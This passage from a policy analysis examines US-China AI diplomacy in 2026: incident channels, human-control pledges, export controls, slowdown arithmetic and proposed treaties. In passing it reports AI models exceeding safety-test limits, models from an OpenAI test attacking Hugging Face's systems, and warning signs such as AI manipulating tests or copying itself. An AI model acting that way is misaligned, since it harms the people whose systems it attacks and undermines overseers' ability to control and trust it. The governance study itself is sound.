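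This is a good defence of studying the history, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, because similarities and differences both count in its favour. It would be better to judge a comparison by whether it suggests something about AI that researchers can check separately. The comparison between chips and uranium meets this standard, because researchers can use data on factories, sales and smuggling to see where it is accurate and where it isn't. The claim that AI needs its own atomic energy agency is much harder to test until someone specifies what the agency would inspect.

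The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests one such question: whether rivals would see a proposal as a way to keep them behind. Hatz cites researchers at RAND who believe the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to object to any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. A treaty that froze every country's stock of advanced chips at its present level would have this effect, because the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China.

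## Will the United States and China agree on limits, and can other countries help?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed in writing to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. They had not agreed to limit what their companies or armed forces build. American officials described further understandings after the two presidents met in November, but no published document contains them.

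### What have the two governments agreed?

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let software start a nuclear war, and neither offered the other a way to check that it was keeping its word.

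When Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). A more positive paper from a research centre at China's Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), credited the visit with making the handling of AI issues "more pragmatic".

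On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that after Xi's subsequent state visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and another round of talks in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

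Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why a definition is needed. An American official might see no reason to tell China that one company's models had attacked another company, while a Chinese official might want to know at once because the same models could have attacked a Chinese network.

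The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to work out joint safety measures for AI, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported. Bessent went further in a television interview, counting an agreement on military AI among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

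But Bessent described that agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and later that no major military operation should start without a human. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first rule but not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

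China's written account doesn't mention a military agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. On AI, it reports only that Xi said the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xi may well have agreed to more in private, but other countries have no text they could use to hold either president to an agreement.

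| Date | Understanding | Where it is recorded | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts by both governments | Any way to check |
| September 2026 | Regular dialogue on AI | Written statements by both governments | What the talks should produce |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments | What counts as an incident |
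| November 2026 | Joint safety measures | Trump's remarks | What the measures are |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions | Bessent's remarks | Which decisions, and any way to check |

### Do the two governments want the same thing?

In public Trump has opposed almost any international control of AI. He told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. On the morning of his Washington summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, concluded that the administration's public position and private diplomacy were not fully consistent, since Bessent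 was proposing a formal channel to China that same week.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the administration objects mainly to rules that bind American companies, since an incident channel doesn't restrict any company. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made roughly this distinction when he wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". If that is the administration's real view, it may accept more hotlines and meetings while refusing every limit on development. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen only partly fit this reading. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he warned there, one day before announcing joint safety measures, that regulation could hamper innovation.

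Xi's language is more cooperative, but China's AI strategy makes his promise hard to interpret. Chinese developers try to win users worldwide with cheap models whose weights anyone can download. If "human control" means control by the developer or the Chinese government, publishing the weights gives up much of that control, because nobody can take them back.

Supporters of open models answer that control by a few companies is the greater danger. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend against the July attack, but their safeguards had blocked the work. The team then used an open Chinese model instead. His example is a good argument for giving defenders access to capable models, but it doesn't show that publishing every model is safe, because attackers can download the same weights.

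The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists AI models from both countries that acted outside the intended limits of a safety test in 2026: Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Moonshot's incident makes it harder for Chinese officials to treat loss of control as a fault of American companies alone.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

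Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins", and that regulation would help China overtake the United States. This argument against regulation holds only if China is close enough to catch up during a slowdown, China keeps going at full speed while American companies hold back, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the accidents a slowdown might prevent.

The American lead over China seems much larger in hardware than in models. The Institute for Progress put Chinese models about eight months behind the frontier, and Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

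Suppose the American lead is eight months, and American developers slow to half speed while Chinese developers keep their pace. In a year the Americans make six months' worth of progress and the Chinese make twelve, so the lead shrinks to two months. It disappears after 16 months, or after eight if the Americans stop completely. In both cases the most advanced American models arrive eight months later than they would have without the slowdown. On these assumptions, the United States acting alone can gain about as much extra time as its lead before China catches up. Amodei hoped for a year or two, which would require a longer lead or slower Chinese progress.

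The assumptions may be too pessimistic about what happens to Chinese progress. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that China has also accused the United States of trying to build a monopoly.

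Chinese developers depend partly on American progress if the accusation is right, and they would have less to copy if that progress slowed. If the Chinese pace fell by half as much as the American pace, the American lead would last twice as long, and the United States could gain 16 months instead of eight. American officials who stress how much China copies therefore weaken the argument that the United States cannot safely slow down. The effect of copying on the gap is uncertain. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

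China also has far fewer chips than the United States, and a developer that reaches the frontier by copying still needs enormous numbers of them to move beyond it. This is the strongest part of Parrack's argument that the United States has room to slow down, though better training methods could weaken it every year.

Amodei accepts part of Trump's argument. He thinks a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and he wants to keep American restrictions on chip exports so that China cannot catch up while American companies slow down. He also says slowing AI worldwide will require cooperation with China. The two positions are consistent from an American point of view, since a larger lead leaves more time to negotiate. But Beijing could see them as a plan to make China's disadvantage permanent, much as the Soviet Union may have seen the Baruch Plan.

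Chinese officials did respond that way. The foreign ministry answered Amodei's September essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Global Times, a state-run newspaper, said the essay was full of measures to contain China and called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI. These complaints are about who would have to slow down, so they don't show whether China would accept a slowdown that applied equally to both countries.

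Other Chinese figures have been more encouraging. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to the United States, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up a dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued that the two sides need only acknowledge that they share certain vulnerabilities, not trust each other first, to have an alert system. But public statements are weak evidence of what a government would give up. Lim and Kok report that China says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it catching up.

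Export controls are part of the dispute, but loosening them is also one of the few concessions the United States could offer. Xi wanted this, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports China's complaint that the controls constrain its companies. The ozone treaty won over China and India partly by paying their extra costs, and access to better chips could play a similar role in an AI agreement. But chips would be harder to withdraw than aid if the other side cheated, because a country can't easily take back what it has sold. Renting out computing power in a monitored data centre would be easier to reverse.

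In November, however, the Trump administration tightened its restrictions to cover overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He said China had ordered few because it was trying to build up its own chip industry. The more that effort succeeds, the less the United States will have to offer China. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

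### What could the two countries agree to?

**Shared warnings** are the least demanding form of agreement. Bessent proposed them to China, and Amodei and Sam Altman asked the Security Council for similar reporting in the same week. A warning could prevent one government from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack. Sun points out that for warnings to work, the two sides would need to name the officials who answer them, agree on categories of incident and set out emergency procedures.

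The main objection to the proposal is that the other side may not answer. When American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The analyst Manoj Harjani also notes that the proposal leaves out private companies, although they will usually be the first to know about an incident. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own test until days after Hugging Face had contained it. Until then, the US government could not have given China an accurate explanation. A government also has reason to keep quiet about an incident that reveals what its most advanced models can do.

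**A narrow ban** would require somewhat more. Amodei suggested to the Security Council that governments start with something every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Under his proposal, they would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and finally a worldwide alert system.

Every major power has already renounced biological weapons, so this ban should be easy to accept. But it may add little, because the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, already covers weapons made with AI. A ban would do more if it required developers to test whether their models can help make such weapons, and to withhold the weights of any models that can. China would then have to accept a limit on its open models, and the United States would have to accept an international rule on its companies.

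**A conditional pact** would require countries to slow down only when agreed danger signs appear. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes this instead of a permanent speed limit. Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two countries will not soon agree on surveillance, censorship or military AI. But neither would benefit from losing control of a system that can copy itself, build its own successors or help someone cause a biological catastrophe.

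Her possible warning signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and an unusual jump in a developer's use of computing power. If the agreed signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified work before anyone reached it.

This design would let each side keep most of its freedom for now, which should make it easier to sign. But it would be hard to operate, because most of the signs are visible only from inside a company. Wagman grants that evaluators placed in American laboratories cannot tell Washington what Beijing is doing, and that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that each side does better by keeping the agreement. The parties could still disagree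 over whether a sign had appeared. OpenAI did not confirm that the July incident crossed the "critical" threshold in its own framework, and a government would have even more reason to dispute a finding that helped its rival.

**A verified slowdown or halt** is the most demanding option. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, under his plan American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing their lead, while the government tried to slow China down. He suggests the 2025 draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence as one possible model for an agreement. Under that treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban some research.

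Pausing first seemed to work in 1963, when Kennedy halted atmospheric nuclear tests and the partial test ban soon followed. But Soviet weapons scientists did not believe Nixon when he gave up biological weapons in 1969. A US pause in AI research would be harder to see from outside than a halt in nuclear tests, so Chinese leaders might not believe it either. A long pause would also use up the lead that Lifland's fallback depends on.

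Inspectors cannot yet verify most limits on computing without intruding deeply into another country's data centres, which would be a practical problem even for a government that didn't share Amodei's objections to a halt.

These proposals could follow one another, but an early step does not guarantee a later one. The 1963 hotline did not restrict any weapons, and the superpowers took nine more years to limit their long-range missiles. An incident channel could fairly soon give officials practice in sharing facts about AI that they would rather hide. A stronger agreement would require them to share much more of this information.

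### Can other countries help?

Most wider efforts have drawn in either the United States or China but have not bound either of them.

| Effort | Who is missing | What binds the members |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits, from Bletchley (2023) to New Delhi (2026) | The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025 | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The United States opposed it | Nothing, since it only assesses evidence |
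| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (2026) | The United States and the other major Western democracies | No limits on AI development announced |
| Paris Call (2026) | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Nothing enforceable |
| Manchester Compact (proposed for 2027) | No country has signed yet | Nothing so far |

The AI summits lost their focus on catastrophic risk as they grew. At Bletchley, 28 countries discussed the risks of the most advanced models. The French government broadened the agenda in 2025, and India's summit in February 2026 focused on using AI and spreading its benefits. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it contained only voluntary initiatives. A host that wants both the United States and China to sign has a strong reason to leave out anything either might refuse.

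The UN panel lacks power, but it could still be useful. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and Beijing may find scientists from many countries more convincing than American chief executives, while Washington may find them more convincing than Chinese officials. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the panel, told the Security Council that the goal was AI that stays demonstrably under human control. Xi used nearly the same words in Washington a day later. This is a small gain, but negotiators would need at least this much shared language to define what they were limiting.

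On 23 November, the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so the deadline will fall under his successor. The Security Council could in theory impose binding rules, but the United States and China can each veto them.

China's own organisation gives it a way to lead without American consent. China launched it in July with 29 countries and promoted it to the developing world as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Many countries without nuclear weapons raised a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The easiest agreement for the United States and China might likewise restrict everyone else, for example by keeping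 the most dangerous models from other countries. That would be hard for China to reconcile with its promise to share, and the countries left out would have reason to keep using the open models they already have.

Britain wants to bring the United States and China into one agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He plans to pursue it while Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The G20 is a sensible choice because it includes both countries, which the Paris Call and China's organisation do not. But the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan reports, and the group normally works by consensus. Burnham may have to drop any requirements on the United States or go ahead without it.

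Smaller countries have more influence where they control something the two powers need. The European Union can order a dangerous model off its market, and the companies that make the most advanced chips and the machines to produce them are mostly in Taiwan and the Netherlands. A group of such countries could require incident reports or outside tests in exchange for access to their markets, chips or machines. They could also supply inspectors neither power fully controls. None of this would stop a government from continuing a secret project at home, and countries that depend on American protection or Chinese trade may not want to use their influence.

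### How likely is an agreement?

The specialists quoted before the September summit mostly expected small steps. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought that a formal agreement or consensus "may be near impossible", but that Trump and Xi could help just by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, expected substantive progress only after the two sides had built trust. Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund advised low expectations because the two governments have different priorities, politics and business models, though he thought talks could prepare the way for more serious coordination. Harjani thought an alert system would be easy to achieve but would do little to reduce competition.

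These are individual judgements, not a survey, but events have so far matched them fairly well. The two governments announced the channel within a week of Bessent's proposal, but two months later they had published nothing that would limit development. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its work before and would do so again, which suggests that some American companies would not resist every limit. Both governments still treat AI as a contest. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

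Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. An agreement that defines an AI incident in writing and names an office in each country that has to respond would be better evidence of progress than another statement about human control. It would give both governments a specific duty, and each could tell fairly quickly whether the other was carrying it out.
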